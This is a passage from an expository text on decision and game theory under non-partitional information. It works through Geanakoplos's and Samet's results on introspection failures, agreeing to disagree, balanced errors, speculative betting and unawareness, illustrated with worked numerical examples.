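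These two properties give the logic S4. The true state ω always belongs to P(ω), the set of states the agent considers possible at ω, and if ω' belongs to P(ω), then P(ω') lies inside P(ω). These sets may now overlap without being equal, so they need not form a partition.

### What kinds of error this allows

Geanakoplos, who first circulated his paper in 1989, compares the agents of economic theory to Sherlock Holmes and most real people to Dr Watson. Holmes draws a conclusion from a dog's doing nothing in the night, which Watson had not thought worth noticing. People also forget things, ignore unpleasant news and take signals at face value. A shopper can easily add up the cost of a basket of goods, but would find it much harder to infer from the prices what the weather must have been around the world. A Bayesian cannot do the first without also doing the second. Mathematical knowledge is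 similarly lopsided, because finding a proof of a conjecture shows that it is true, but failing to find one does not show that it is false.

One of Geanakoplos's examples is an agent who receives two reports, each of them good or bad, and remembers only the good ones.

| First and second report | What the agent considers possible |
|---|---|
| good, good | good, good |
| good, bad | good, good; good, bad |
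| bad, good | good, good; bad, good |
| bad, bad | all four combinations |

This agent never mistakes a bad report for a good one, so whatever it knows is true. Positive introspection also holds, because an agent that remembers that the first report was good would remember this in every state it considers possible. But if both reports were bad, the agent does not know that the first was good, and it does not know that it lacks this knowledge, because it thinks both may have been good, in which case it would know. If it understood its own habits, it could infer that both were bad from having no memory of a good one.

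Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, gives a more general reason why limited agents might lack negative introspection but keep positive introspection. Suppose an agent can know only propositions up to a certain level of complexity, and that adding "not" or "the agent knows that" never makes a proposition simpler. If a proposition φ is too complex for the agent to know, negative introspection requires the agent to know that it does not know φ. The agent cannot know this either, because it is at least as complex as φ. Positive introspection causes no such problem if "the agent knows that it knows φ" is no more complex than "the agent knows φ". That assumption is debatable. If each added "the agent knows that" made a proposition more complex by a fixed amount, positive introspection would also fail, because it requires an agent that knows φ to know an endless series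 of such propositions.

### The ozone example

Geanakoplos's simplest example has two states. In state a the ozone layer is disintegrating, and in state b it is not. A disintegrating layer would emit gamma rays, which would surprise scientists and lead them to discover the cause. If there are no gamma rays, the scientists do not notice their absence, because they never thought to look for them. So

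P(a) = {a} and P(b) = {a, b}

The scientists know a exactly when a is true, so K({a}) = {a}. At b they do not know a, and they do not know that they do not know it, because they cannot rule out state a, where they would know it. In symbols, ¬K({a}) = {b} and K({b}) is empty, so negative introspection fails at b.

Suppose each state has prior probability 1/2. The scientists' posterior for a is 1 at a and 1/2 at b, so on average it is

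1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

although the prior is only 1/2. The same thing happened to the listener who learned from a hen's clucking but not from its silence.

Like that listener, the scientists do not know their own posteriors, because at b they consider a possible, and at a their posterior would be different. Positive introspection therefore holds for what they know but not for how probable they think things are. Fukuda traces this difference to the fact that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1. Assigning a probability below 1 to a is the same as assigning a probability above 0 to b, so an agent who always recognised its positive degrees of belief would also recognise when it was not certain of something. The same argument does not work for knowledge, because not knowing a is different from knowing b.

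The scientists could correct their mistake if they knew P. At b they would reason that if the ozone layer were disintegrating, they would consider only a possible. Since they consider both states possible, it must be intact. In general, an agent who understands its own P can treat the set it considers possible as a signal, and keep only the states that would have produced the same set:

P̂(ω) = {ω' : P(ω') = P(ω)}

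As with any signal, the sets P̂(ω) always form a partition. Here they are {a} and {b}. The corrected posteriors for a are 1 and 0, which average to the prior of 1/2. (Geanakoplos also shows how to redescribe the uncorrected agent as a Bayesian who has a partition but the wrong prior.)

### Agreement without negative introspection

To apply Aumann's theorem to such agents, we can still define common knowledge by public events. We can also still find the smallest public event around ω by following chains of states that agents consider possible, but a step from one state to another may no longer be reversible. In the ozone example, if the scientists are the only agents, a is reachable from b but b is not reachable from a, so the smallest public event is {a} around a and {a, b} around b. Since one such event can lie inside another, they are no longer the cells of a meet.

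Samet's theorem, in its simplest form, assumes that agents have a common prior over finitely many states, each with positive probability. If every agent's knowledge satisfies truth and positive introspection, and their posteriors for an event A are common knowledge at some state, then these posteriors are equal.

Let F be a public event that contains the true state and on which each agent's posterior for A is constant. Let q be one agent's posterior for A on F. We want to show that q is the probability of A given F, which does not depend on the agent.

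1. Put two states in the same group if the agent considers the same states possible at both. These groups are the sets P̂(ω). They do not overlap, and each group that contains a state in F lies entirely inside F. This is because every state ω' in the group of ω belongs to P(ω') by truth, and P(ω') = P(ω) ⊆ F.
2. For each ω in F, the set P(ω) is a union of groups. If it contains ω', it contains P(ω') by positive introspection, and P(ω') contains the whole group of ω'. One of the groups in P(ω) is the group of ω itself. At states in any other group in P(ω), the agent considers a strictly smaller set possible.
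3. A has probability q in every group inside F. To show this, start with the smallest sets P(ω). Each of these consists of a single group, in which A has probability q by assumption. Now take a larger set P(ω), and suppose we have already dealt with all smaller ones. A has probability q in P(ω) as a whole and in each group within it other than that of ω. If we subtract those groups, A must also have probability q in what remains, which is the group of ω.
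4. F is a union of groups that do not overlap, so by the sure-thing principle A has probability q in F.

Suppose, for example, that someone has tossed a coin, and the scientists give heads probability 1/2 whether or not there are gamma rays. When there are rays, they consider only states with a disintegrating ozone layer possible, so heads has probability 1/2 given those states. When there are none, they consider all states possible, so heads also has probability 1/2 across all states. Heads must then have probability 1/2 given that the ozone layer is intact, so scientists who had noticed the absence of gamma rays would also have given it probability 1/2.

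This is true in general, because the groups in the proof are the cells of the corrected partition. When an agent's opinion is common knowledge, it is the opinion the agent would have held after correcting its mistake. The mistake still matters for other opinions. At b, the scientists' opinion about the ozone layer itself is wrong by Bayesian standards. They do not know their own posterior, so it cannot be common knowledge and the theorem does not apply to it.

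Samet also considers agents who may "know" false things. Positive introspection alone is then enough for agreement if no agent ever rules out every state and the prior gives probability zero to all states in which someone "knows" something false. The condition on the prior is strong, since it means such mistakes almost never happen.

### Infinitely many states

Step 3 starts from the smallest sets the agent considers possible, but an infinite model may have no smallest sets. Samet (1992) shows in *Agreeing to Disagree in Infinite Information Structures* that the theorem can fail in that case, whereas Aumann's theorem still holds for countably infinite partitions.

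In outline, Samet's counterexample has chance pick a point between 0 and 1, and agent 2 learns nothing about it. If the point is in the left third, agent 1 considers the left two thirds possible. If it is in the right third, agent 1 considers the right two thirds possible. Let X be an event with probability slightly below 1/2 in each outer third and above 1/2 by the same amount in the middle third. Whenever the point is in an outer third, agent 1 gives X probability 1/2, because the middle third makes up the difference. But the middle third is counted in both cases, so the overall probability of X is below 1/2.

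Samet must still define what agent 1 considers possible when the point is in the middle third, where X is too probable. He divides this third in a similar way, with the difference reversed, and continues inside ever smaller middle parts, using more overlapping sets at each stage so that the corrections still fit. Agent 1 then gives X probability 1/2 at every point, while agent 2 always gives it the lower overall probability, and this is common knowledge. In a finite model, the procedure would have to stop at some smallest set, where the remaining discrepancy would give agent 1 a different posterior.

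The theorem does hold for infinite models if there are only countably many sets an agent may consider possible and no infinite sequence of them in which each is strictly smaller than the last. Samet's 1990 paper guarantees this by assuming that everything an agent knows at a state follows from finitely many facts. This seems a mild restriction on human knowledge, but it has to be added to the model as a separate assumption.

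### Disagreement without positive introspection

If we drop positive introspection as well, agents can agree to disagree even with three states. Let 1, 2 and 3 be equally likely, and suppose one agent has

P(1) = P(2) = {1, 2} and P(3) = {2, 3}

This agent always considers the true state possible, so it never knows anything false. At state 3, it considers states 2 and 3 possible and rules out state 1. But at state 2, it would consider state 1 possible. At state 3 it therefore knows that the state is 2 or 3, but does not know that it knows this.

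Let A = {2}. At every state, the agent considers two equally likely states possible, one of which is 2, so it gives A probability 1/2. A partner with no information always gives A probability 1/3. Since these probabilities are the same at every state, they are common knowledge, and the two agree to disagree.

The sure-thing principle fails here because the sets overlap and state 2 counts twice. If the agent corrected its mistake, its partition would be {1, 2} and {3}, and its posterior for A would be 1/2 in the first cell and 0 in the second. Its partner could then learn from hearing the posterior.

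Samet's theorem also allows overlapping sets, but positive introspection lets us subtract the overlap. Suppose we change P(2) to {2} and leave P(1) and P(3) unchanged. Positive introspection now holds, and the agent is certain of A at 2, so its posterior is no longer the same at every state.

### Balanced errors

Positive introspection is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. Suppose an agent has P(1) = P(3) = {1, 2, 3} and P(2) = {2, 3}. Positive introspection fails at 2, because the agent considers 3 possible there, and at 3 it would also consider 1 possible. At 1 and 3 the agent rules out no state, so its posterior for any event is the prior probability. If its posterior for an event is the same at all three states, it must therefore equal the prior at 2 as well. The agent then cannot agree to disagree with an uninformed partner, whose posterior is also the prior.

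Geanakoplos found a condition that separates the errors that permit disagreement from those that do not. An event E is self-evident to an agent if, whenever E occurs, the agent considers only states in E possible. The agent is balanced with respect to E if each set C that it may consider possible at states in E can be given a weight λ(C) such that, for every state ω in E, the weights of the sets containing ω add up to 1. The agent is balanced if this is possible for every self-evident event. The weights may be negative. If nonnegative weights suffice for every self-evident event, the agent is positively balanced, a stronger condition that matters for bets.

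A partition is balanced because every self-evident event is a union of cells, and we can give each cell weight 1. The ozone scientists are balanced too. Their self-evident events are {a} and {a, b}, and each is also a set they may consider possible, so for each event we can give that set weight 1 and any other set weight 0.

| P(1), P(2), P(3) | Positive introspection | Weights that count 1, 2 and 3 once each |
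|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} | no | none |
| {1, 2}, {2}, {2, 3} | yes | 1 for {1, 2}, −1 for {2}, 1 for {2, 3} |
| {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | no | 1 for {1, 2, 3}, 0 for {2, 3} |

In the first row, {1, 2} and {2, 3} both need weight 1 because they are the only sets containing states 1 and 3, respectively. State 2 then counts twice, and there is no other set to correct this. In the second row, the agent may also consider {2} possible, and its negative weight removes the extra count.

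Truth and balancedness together rule out agreeing to disagree. Suppose an agent's posterior for A is q throughout a public event E. For each set C that the agent may consider possible in E, p(A ∩ C) = q × p(C). Multiplying each equation by λ(C) and adding them up gives p(A ∩ E) = q × p(E), because every state in E counts exactly once. Therefore q = p(A | E), and the same holds for every other agent.

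Truth and positive introspection imply balancedness, so Samet's theorem for finite models follows. The subtractions in step 3 of its proof show how to find the weights and why some may have to be negative.

Geanakoplos proves a converse for opinions about the expected value of a quantity, including probabilities. If an agent satisfies truth but is not balanced, we can find a prior, a quantity and a partner with a partition such that the two agree to disagree. Suppose that, for some self-evident event E, no weights on the sets the agent may consider possible in E count every state in E exactly once. By linear algebra, we can then assign a number to each state in E so that the numbers add up to zero over each of those sets but not over E. If all states are equally likely, the agent expects the number to be zero whenever E occurs, while a partner who knows only whether E has occurred expects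 a nonzero number.

For the agent in the first row of the table, we can assign the numbers −1, 1 and −1 to states 1, 2 and 3. They add up to 0 over {1, 2} and over {2, 3}, but to −1 over all three states, so the agent expects 0 and its uninformed partner expects −1/3. The event {2} also produced a disagreement because the numbers are positive only at state 2.

The condition is exact only across all priors and quantities, so two agents who are not balanced may still agree about a particular question. Balancedness is also harder to interpret than positive introspection, because it describes how an agent's errors at different states offset one another, and we cannot tell whether they do from the agent's reasoning at any one state.

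### Putting knowledge together

People can also share what they know instead of just announcing probabilities. If they have partitions, each can then rule out every state that any of them rules out, so the states that remain possible for the group are the intersection of their cells. Crescenzi (2026) shows in *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* that this rule can miss something when knowledge is not partitional.

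His first example gives Bob the possibility correspondence from the ozone example, while Carol reasons perfectly but has no information. At b neither of them can rule out a, so the intersection of their possible states contains both. But if Bob tells Carol what he knows and what he would know in each state, she can infer that the state is b, because at a he would know it was a. She can then tell him, so the group can find out the true state even though the intersection leaves it open.

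With more complicated errors, the result can depend on the order in which someone reasons. Crescenzi gives an example with four states and three people, where the difference appears in states 3 and 4.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible at 3 | {3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} | {3, 4} |
| Possible at 4 | {1, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} | {3, 4} |

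Suppose someone hears everything the three know and has full powers of introspection. If this listener combines their knowledge first, the intersection is the same at states 3 and 4, so reflecting on it afterwards cannot separate them. A listener who first reflects on each person's knowledge can tell the two states apart, because the first person considers different states possible at 3 and at 4. This difference disappears in the intersection because the other two rule out state 1.

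Crescenzi distinguishes seven ways of revising knowledge, according to how introspective people are and in what order they reason. He takes no position on which order is correct. With partitions, all seven ways give the same result. In some groups, no single member can make all the inferences that the others make, and two members have to exchange their conclusions in a second round to reach everything the group can know. His model also requires people to report what they would know in every possible state, which is demanding for someone like Bob. If Bob can give such a report, he already has all the information he needs to correct himself and just hasn't drawn the inference.

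### Unawareness

Many economists thought that models without negative introspection could represent unawareness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) explain why in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, using the example of a homeowner who plans a house without foreseeing that city regulations forbid a driveway in the chosen place. He does not know about the regulations, and it would be absurd to claim that he knows he does not know about them.

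But a failure of negative introspection is not enough for unawareness. In a version of the Holmes story by Dekel and colleagues, a dog barks if there is a human intruder (state a), a cat howls if there is a canine intruder (state b), and neither makes a sound if there is no intruder (state c). Watson draws no conclusion from silence, so P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. At c he does not know that there is a human intruder, does not know that he does not know this, and so on at every level. If we take this as the test for unawareness, he is unaware of a human intruder at c, even though he considers one possible. By the same test, he is also aware of his own unawareness of one.

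Dekel and colleagues show that the problem is general. Let U(E) be the event that the agent is unaware of E. They propose that unawareness should satisfy three conditions:

1. An agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
2. An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event E.
3. An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

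In a model with a possibility correspondence, these conditions imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The first step is condition 3, and the second applies condition 1 to the event U(E). By condition 2, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the set Ω of all states. But an agent in such a model always knows Ω, because it never considers anything outside Ω possible. An agent who is unaware of something does not understand the whole set of states, so the model gives the agent too much understanding.

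*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes the claim that the theorem rules out all standard models of unawareness. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may be inadequate for one, but that there is no reason to reject them for the other two.

Most economists who work on unawareness have instead made the model richer. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) introduced a generalised model that permits unawareness and satisfies the conditions proposed for unawareness up to that time. Models of this kind have several sets of states, some describing the world in more detail than others. The states an agent considers possible may belong to a less detailed set than the true state does. For example, Holmes's states specify whether there was an intruder and whether the dog barked, while Watson's specify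 only whether there was an intruder, so Watson does not consider whether the dog barked.

Galanis's *Unawareness of Theorems* (2007) uses such a model to show that unawareness can also lead people to misjudge what others know. Holmes knows that if the dog did not bark, there was no intruder. Watson is unaware of this connection and has ruled out every other way Holmes could have found out, so he concludes that Holmes does not know whether there was an intruder.

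In this model people can agree to disagree. Their posteriors must be equal if they are common knowledge when expressed in terms that everyone is aware of. But Holmes's actual posterior may differ from the one Watson attributes to him, because it depends on a connection that Watson cannot take into account. Exchanging opinions may not remove the difference, because Watson can learn from what Holmes tells him only within the limits of his own awareness.

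## Which errors make information harmful and permit bets, 1989 to 1992

Agents who ignore their own ignorance cannot agree to disagree if their errors are balanced, but they can still lose money. In 1989 Geanakoplos asked whether more information can make such agents worse off, and whether others can profit by betting against them. With partitions, neither can happen. A finer partition never lowers the expected payoff, and it cannot be common knowledge that both sides expect to gain from a bet. Without partitions, the answers depend on the kind of error.

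Geanakoplos's agents take what they learn at face value. At state ω, such an agent conditionalises its prior on P(ω) and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. It calculates correctly but never asks why it considers these states possible and not others. We measure how well it actually does by averaging its actual payoffs over all the states, weighted by the prior.

### Two people who lose by knowing more

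Suppose there are three states, a, b and c, with prior probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Dora has

P(a) = {a, b}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {b, c}

Someone offers Dora a bet that wins $1 at b and loses $1 at a and c. At a, she gives b probability (3/7)/(5/7) = 3/5, so she expects to gain 3/5 − 2/5 = $1/5 and accepts. The same calculation leads her to accept at c, and at b she is certain to win. She therefore always accepts, and on average she loses 4/7 − 3/7 = $1/7. If she had known nothing, she would have calculated this expected loss and refused.

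Dora never knows anything false, and positive introspection holds. A dishonest bookmaker could put her in this position using only true statements. When the state is a, he tells her it is not c, and when it is c, he tells her it is not a. If she asked herself when he would say this, she would know the state. Because she does not, she bets at a and at c on the chance that the state is b, and loses. If she could plan in advance, knowing her own P, she would accept the bet only at b and expect to gain $3/7.

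Frank makes a different mistake. His three states are equally likely, and he has

P(a) = P(c) = {a, b, c} and P(b) = {b, c}

He can take a bet that loses $2 at a and b and wins $3 at c. At a and c he expects to lose $1/3, so he refuses. At b he has ruled out a, so he expects to gain (−2 + 3)/2 = $1/2 and accepts. He bets only at b, where he loses $2, so his average loss is $2/3. Like Dora, he would have refused if he had known nothing.

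Other errors are harmless. The scientists in the ozone example know that the layer is disintegrating when it is, but cannot tell whether it is disintegrating when it is intact. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and a bet wins $1 if the layer is disintegrating and loses $2 if it is intact. The scientists accept only when they know they will win, so they gain $0.50 on average.

### Nested information and ordered memory

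Geanakoplos calls P nested if, whenever two of the sets P(ω) overlap, one contains the other. Dora's information is not nested, because {a, b} and {b, c} overlap and neither contains the other. Frank's is nested, but he lacks positive introspection, because at b he rules out a but considers c possible, and at c he would not rule out a. The scientists' information has both properties.

Nested information can be understood as memory kept in a fixed order. The agent has a list of yes-or-no facts, arranged by date or by importance, and at each state remembers only the answers from the top of the list down to some point. That point may vary with the state, for instance because some patterns of answers are easier to remember. If two such memories contradict each other, their sets of possible states are disjoint. Otherwise, one memory goes further down the list, and its set lies inside the other's.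 Geanakoplos proves that every truthful and nested P can be described this way, if we may split states into copies that the agent cannot tell apart.

The agent who receives two reports and remembers only the good ones has information that is not nested. After a good report and then a bad one, it remembers only the first, and after a bad report and then a good one, it remembers only the second. Another agent remembers both reports if they are the same, only the first if they are good and then bad, and neither if they are bad and then good. This agent also forgets some reports, but its information is nested because it never remembers the second report without the first.

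The difference can cost money. Suppose all four combinations of reports are equally likely, and a bet wins $3 if both are good, loses $2 if exactly one is good, and pays nothing if both are bad. The agent who remembers only good reports accepts whenever at least one is good. When only one is good, it thinks the other is equally likely to be good or bad, so it expects to gain $0.50. But its average result is (3 − 2 − 2 + 0)/4 = −$0.25. The scientists also fail to take in one kind of news but are not harmed, so ignoring bad news does not in itself make someone easy to exploit.

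### When information never hurts

Geanakoplos proved that if an agent's P satisfies truth and positive introspection and is nested, the agent always does at least as well on average as someone with a coarser partition. If any of the three conditions fails, the agent does worse for some prior and some decision.

The proof that the conditions are sufficient can treat each cell D of the coarser partition separately, because at every state in D the agent considers only states in D possible. Within each cell, it compares the agent with someone who knows only that D has occurred. The proof is by induction on the number of states in D, and the one-state case is trivial.

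1. Let S be the set of states in D at which the agent rules out nothing in D. At these states it takes some action a* that is best for D as a whole, so it does exactly as well there as the less informed person who always takes a*. (If S is empty, let a* be any action that is best for D.)
2. At every other state in D, the agent considers some smaller set possible. Take the largest of these smaller sets, meaning those not contained in another of them. Any two of them are disjoint, because P is nested. By truth, they cover all of D outside S.
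3. By positive introspection, an agent in one of these sets considers only states in that set possible. In particular, none of the sets contains a state from S. Each set is therefore a smaller version of the original problem, and by the induction hypothesis the agent does at least as well there as someone who always takes a*.
4. S and these sets together make up D without overlapping, so adding the results gives the theorem for D.

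The argument fails at step 2 for Dora, because her two largest sets share the state b, and at step 3 for Frank, because his set {b, c} contains c, where he rules out nothing. Truth is necessary too. When Anne mishears a 9 and thinks the card is from 5 to 8, she will accept a bet that wins $1 on those four cards, loses $5 on a 9 and pays nothing otherwise. She loses (5 − 4)/9 = $1/9 on average, and would have refused the bet without information.

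Suppose several agents forecast a quantity X, and the sum of their forecasts is common knowledge. McKelvey and Page showed that if each agent's information is a partition, the forecasts must be equal. Geanakoplos uses the theorem to extend this result to agents who satisfy the three conditions, by treating a forecast as a decision whose loss is the squared error.

All averages here are over a public event on which the sum of the agents' forecasts is constant. Let x be the average of X, and let f be one agent's forecast. Since information does not hurt, the average of (X − f)² is at most the average of (X − x)². Expanding and rearranging shows that twice the average of (X − x)f is at least the average of (f − x)². The sum of (X − x)f over the agents averages to zero, because the forecasts have a constant sum and X − x averages to zero. Each agent's average of (f − x)² is therefore also zero,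 so every forecast equals x.

### Bets that both sides know about

A partner who takes the other side of Dora's bet and knows nothing about the state expects to win $1/7 from her, while Dora expects to gain at every state. It is therefore common knowledge that both expect to gain, which is impossible with partitions. Yet they cannot agree to disagree about the value of the bet or the probability of any event. Dora's information satisfies truth and positive introspection, so if her opinion is common knowledge, it must be the same as her partner's. Her opinion of the bet's value is not common knowledge here, because she expects to gain $1/5 at a and c but $1 at b. It is common knowledge only that she expects to gain something.

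The signs of the weights that balance her errors explain this. The weights are 1 for {a, b}, −1 for {b} and 1 for {b, c}. The proof of agreement multiplies equations by the weights and adds them up, and an equation still holds when we multiply it by −1.

But "expects to gain" is an inequality, and multiplying by −1 reverses it. The sum of the prior times the payoff is 1/7 over {a, b}, 3/7 over {b} and 1/7 over {b, c}. All three are positive, but with the weights we get

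1/7 − 3/7 + 1/7 = −1/7

which is Dora's average loss.

We therefore need nonnegative weights to exclude commonly known bets. An agent is positively balanced if such weights exist for every self-evident event. If a truthful and positively balanced agent expects to gain throughout a public event, then adding up its expected gains with these weights shows that it does gain on average over that event. The two sides of a bet cannot both gain on average, since one pays what the other receives.

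Conversely, suppose that for some self-evident event E there are no such weights. Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, then lets us assign a payoff to each state in E so that the payoffs add up to at least zero over every set the agent may consider possible in E, but to less than zero over E. If we raise every payoff by a small enough amount, the sums over the agent's sets become positive and the sum over E stays negative. When all states are equally likely, the agent accepts this bet whenever E occurs, and a partner who knows only whether E has occurred is happy to offer it.

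Frank is positively balanced, with weight 1 for {a, b, c} and 0 for {b, c}. His bet at b does not contradict the result, because he does not know that he is betting. At b he considers c possible, and at c he would refuse the bet.

Geanakoplos describes an agent as knowing what it is doing if it would take the same action at every state it considers possible. For such an agent, truth and positive balancedness ensure that information never hurts, even without positive introspection or nestedness. The event that the agent takes a particular action is then self-evident, and the action is best in every set the agent may consider possible within that event. Summing over these sets with non-negative weights shows that the action is also best for the event as a whole. The agent therefore behaves exactly like one with a partition whose cells correspond to its actions, so its actions do not reveal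 its errors. For example, Watson's failure to notice the dog's silence makes no difference if hearing it bark would not have changed his decision.

If everyone's actions are common knowledge and everyone is truthful and positively balanced, a single public event could replace each person's information without changing what anyone does. Geanakoplos concludes that in such cases "asymmetric information provides no explanation whatsoever of behavior".

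Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1990), in *On the logic of "agreeing to disagree" type results*, reach the contrast between opinions and bets from the other direction. Geanakoplos takes a kind of disagreement and asks which errors permit it. They take agents who satisfy truth and positive introspection and ask which kinds of disagreement these agents can have. They treat "A has probability 1/3" or "the bet has a positive expected value" as a property that a set of states either has or lacks. Two features of a property matter:

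- It is preserved under disjoint unions if, whenever two disjoint sets have it, so does their union.
- It is preserved under differences if, whenever a set and a smaller set inside it have it, so do the states left over.

Suppose two properties have both features, and no set can have both properties. Then it cannot be common knowledge that the set one agent considers possible has the first property and the set the other considers possible has the second. The proof follows the same steps as the proof of Samet's theorem. We work upwards from the smallest sets and subtract the parts already covered, which requires differences. We then combine the remaining pieces, which requires disjoint unions. With partitions there is nothing to subtract, so disjoint unions are enough.

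Having a particular probability is preserved under both disjoint unions and differences. Having a positive expected value is preserved under disjoint unions but not under differences. For example, Dora's bet has a positive expected value in {a, b} and in {b}, but a negative one in {a}. Not having probability 1/2 isn't preserved under disjoint unions, which is why it can be common knowledge that Bob gives heads probability 1/2 and that Anne, who has seen the coin, does not.

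This approach covers properties that have nothing to do with probability, and it explains why opinions and bets differ without calculating weights. But it does not apply to Frank, who lacks positive introspection, while Geanakoplos's conditions do apply to him.

### Bets in equilibrium

Many real bets are not common knowledge when people commit to them. Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, contrasts a trade sealed by a handshake with one in which two traders send orders to a market maker, who carries them out only if they match. A trader who sends an order does not yet know whether the trade will happen.

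To study such cases, Geanakoplos extends the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium. A strategy assigns the player an action at each state, and must assign the same action at any two states where the player considers the same states possible. The players are in equilibrium if, at every state, each player's action is best given the states that player considers possible and the actions the others' strategies assign there. A bet takes place only if both players accept. Refusing brings a tiny reward, so nobody accepts out of indifference.

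Dora and her uninformed partner have an equilibrium in which they always bet, and another in which they never do. Frank and an uninformed partner also have an equilibrium with betting, in which the partner always offers the bet and Frank accepts only at b, where he loses $2. The partner is willing to offer the bet because he knows Frank will accept only when Frank loses. Frank also knows his partner's strategy, but doesn't realise that he accepts only when he is sure to lose.

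The scientists' error can also arise at a racecourse. Suppose a man's favourite horse is equally likely to win or lose. He knows when it has won, but when it has lost he cannot face the news and considers both results possible. A bet on the horse wins him $1 or loses him 50 cents. If he thought his partner would always bet, he would accept even after the horse had lost, because he would expect to gain 25 cents. But an uninformed partner would lose 25 cents on average, and so refuses.

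A partner who knew the result would want to bet only when the horse had lost. In equilibrium, the man knows this. Although he ignores the news from the track, he understands that he will lose any bet his partner accepts, so he refuses to bet.

No bet can take place in equilibrium if all players satisfy truth and positive introspection and have nested information. Suppose each player can guarantee a certain payoff by always refusing, and no combination of strategies gives everyone at least this much on average unless everyone refuses. Once we fix the others' strategies, each player faces an ordinary decision. Information never hurts a player who meets the three conditions, so the expected payoff is at least what it would be with no information, and hence at least what refusing guarantees. This is true of everyone, so everyone refuses. If some player violates one of the three conditions, we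 can find payoffs, and partners whose information forms partitions, for which the theorem fails.

Geanakoplos's conditions thus form a series, each stricter than the one before, and all of them include truth. The table gives a three-state example of each.

| P(a), P(b), P(c) | Condition satisfied, besides truth | Commonly known disagreement | Commonly known bet | Any bet in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
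| {a, b}, {a, b}, {b, c} | none of those below | possible | possible | possible |
| {a, b}, {b}, {b, c} (Dora) | balanced | impossible | possible | possible |
| {a, b, c}, {b, c}, {a, b, c} (Frank) | positively balanced | impossible | impossible | possible |
| {a, b, c}, {b}, {a, b, c} | positive introspection and nested | impossible | impossible | impossible |

"Possible" means that it happens for some priors, payoffs and partners. The last agent still does not have a partition, since at a and c it does not notice that it has failed to learn b. Ruling out speculation therefore does not require negative introspection. Positive introspection does not follow the order of the series, because Frank lacks it but is harder to exploit than Dora, who has it.

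The result also applies to markets where traders learn from prices. If the original allocation is efficient and all traders satisfy the three conditions, there is no trade in equilibrium. But traders must work out everything that the price reveals about the state, and only their private information may be faulty. Learning that much from prices would be hard for traders like Geanakoplos's shopper, who can add up a bill but cannot infer the weather around the world from the prices. If traders use prices only to work out what they can afford, they may speculate even when they have partitions.

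### Misreading signals while predicting other players

The man at the racecourse is safe from an informed partner only because he knows the partner's strategy. In this theory, players may misunderstand what they learn about the state, but never what the others would do in each state. Geanakoplos admits that this is a limitation. A player might ignore a piece of news because the others' response to it would make it more unpleasant, but the model does not allow a player's errors to depend on the others' moves. Geanakoplos also accepts that his players cannot reach an equilibrium by pure reasoning, since they do not fully understand the model. He suggests that we can still regard an equilibrium as an agreement from which nobody wants to deviate.

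Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos (1992), in *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures*, defend the combination. They assume that people are unaware of how they process information. Few newspaper readers, for example, ask how an article would have read if the facts had been different. They reject the idea that the players' errors are common knowledge and the players cannot help making them. Single-person decision theory already allows someone to be wrong about which state is true while knowing what each action would lead to in every state. They consider it no less reasonable to assume that players in a game also know the other players' moves, because what an action leads to depends on those moves.

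Mistakes about the state can still lead to mistakes about what someone is doing now. Brandenburger and colleagues illustrate this with Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins $1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses $1 if they do not. The state affects the payoffs only through the players' choices.

| State | Probability | Possible for player 1 | Player 1 plays | Possible for player 2 | Player 2 plays |
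|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | {1} | heads | {1, 4, 5} | heads |
| 2 | 3/20 | {1, 2} | heads | {2, 3, 6} | tails |
| 3 | 3/20 | {1, 3} | heads | {2, 3, 6} | tails |
| 4 | 3/20 | {4, 6} | tails | {1, 4, 5} | heads |
| 5 | 3/20 | {5, 6} | tails | {1, 4, 5} | heads |
| 6 | 1/5 | {6} | tails | {2, 3, 6} | tails |

Player 2 has a partition and always expects to gain $1/5. Player 1 is certain to win at states 1 and 6, and at the other states assigns probability 4/7 to a match and expects to gain $1/7. In fact the choices match only at states 1 and 6, so player 1 loses $1/5 on average. At state 2, player 1 knows that player 2 plays heads at state 1 and tails at state 2, but does not infer that the state must be 2 from not having learned that it is 1. Like Dora, player 1 satisfies truth and positive introspection but is not positively balanced.

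Errors can also help everyone. In a three-player game that Brandenburger and colleagues take from Aumann, players 1 and 2 can secure $3 for each of the three players by cooperating, whatever player 3 does. But player 1 can get $8 by deviating when player 3 chooses B, and player 2 can get $8 by deviating when player 3 chooses A. Cooperation is therefore stable only if player 1 always gives B a probability of at most 3/8 and player 2 always gives A at most 3/8. With partitions and a common prior, each player's opinions average to the prior, so the prior probabilities of A and B would total at most 3/4. They must total 1, because player 3 has to choose one of them, so cooperation is not stable and rational players end up with $1 each. Players with suitable errors can hold both opinions, and each receives $3.

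Brandenburger and colleagues prove that, for the players' own decisions, errors of this kind are interchangeable with differences in priors. Any equilibrium between players who misread their information corresponds to one in which they have partitions but different priors, and vice versa. This may be one source of different priors. It also means we cannot tell from the players' choices alone whether they misread their signals or started with different opinions.

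Geanakoplos's account of Odysseus extends the assumption of correct prediction, because Odysseus must predict his own behaviour. Circe warns him that the Sirens' song lures ships onto the rocks, so he puts wax in his men's ears and has himself tied to the mast. When he hears the song, he forgets the warning. Beautiful singing is almost always worth a closer listen, so he tries to steer towards it. He notices the ropes but does not ask how he came to be tied up. Geanakoplos prefers this to the explanation that Odysseus cares too much about immediate pleasure, which does not suit a man who is always planning ahead. The combination of foresight and error is convincing here because Odysseus makes his plan before he hears the song and loses his foresight only when he hears it.

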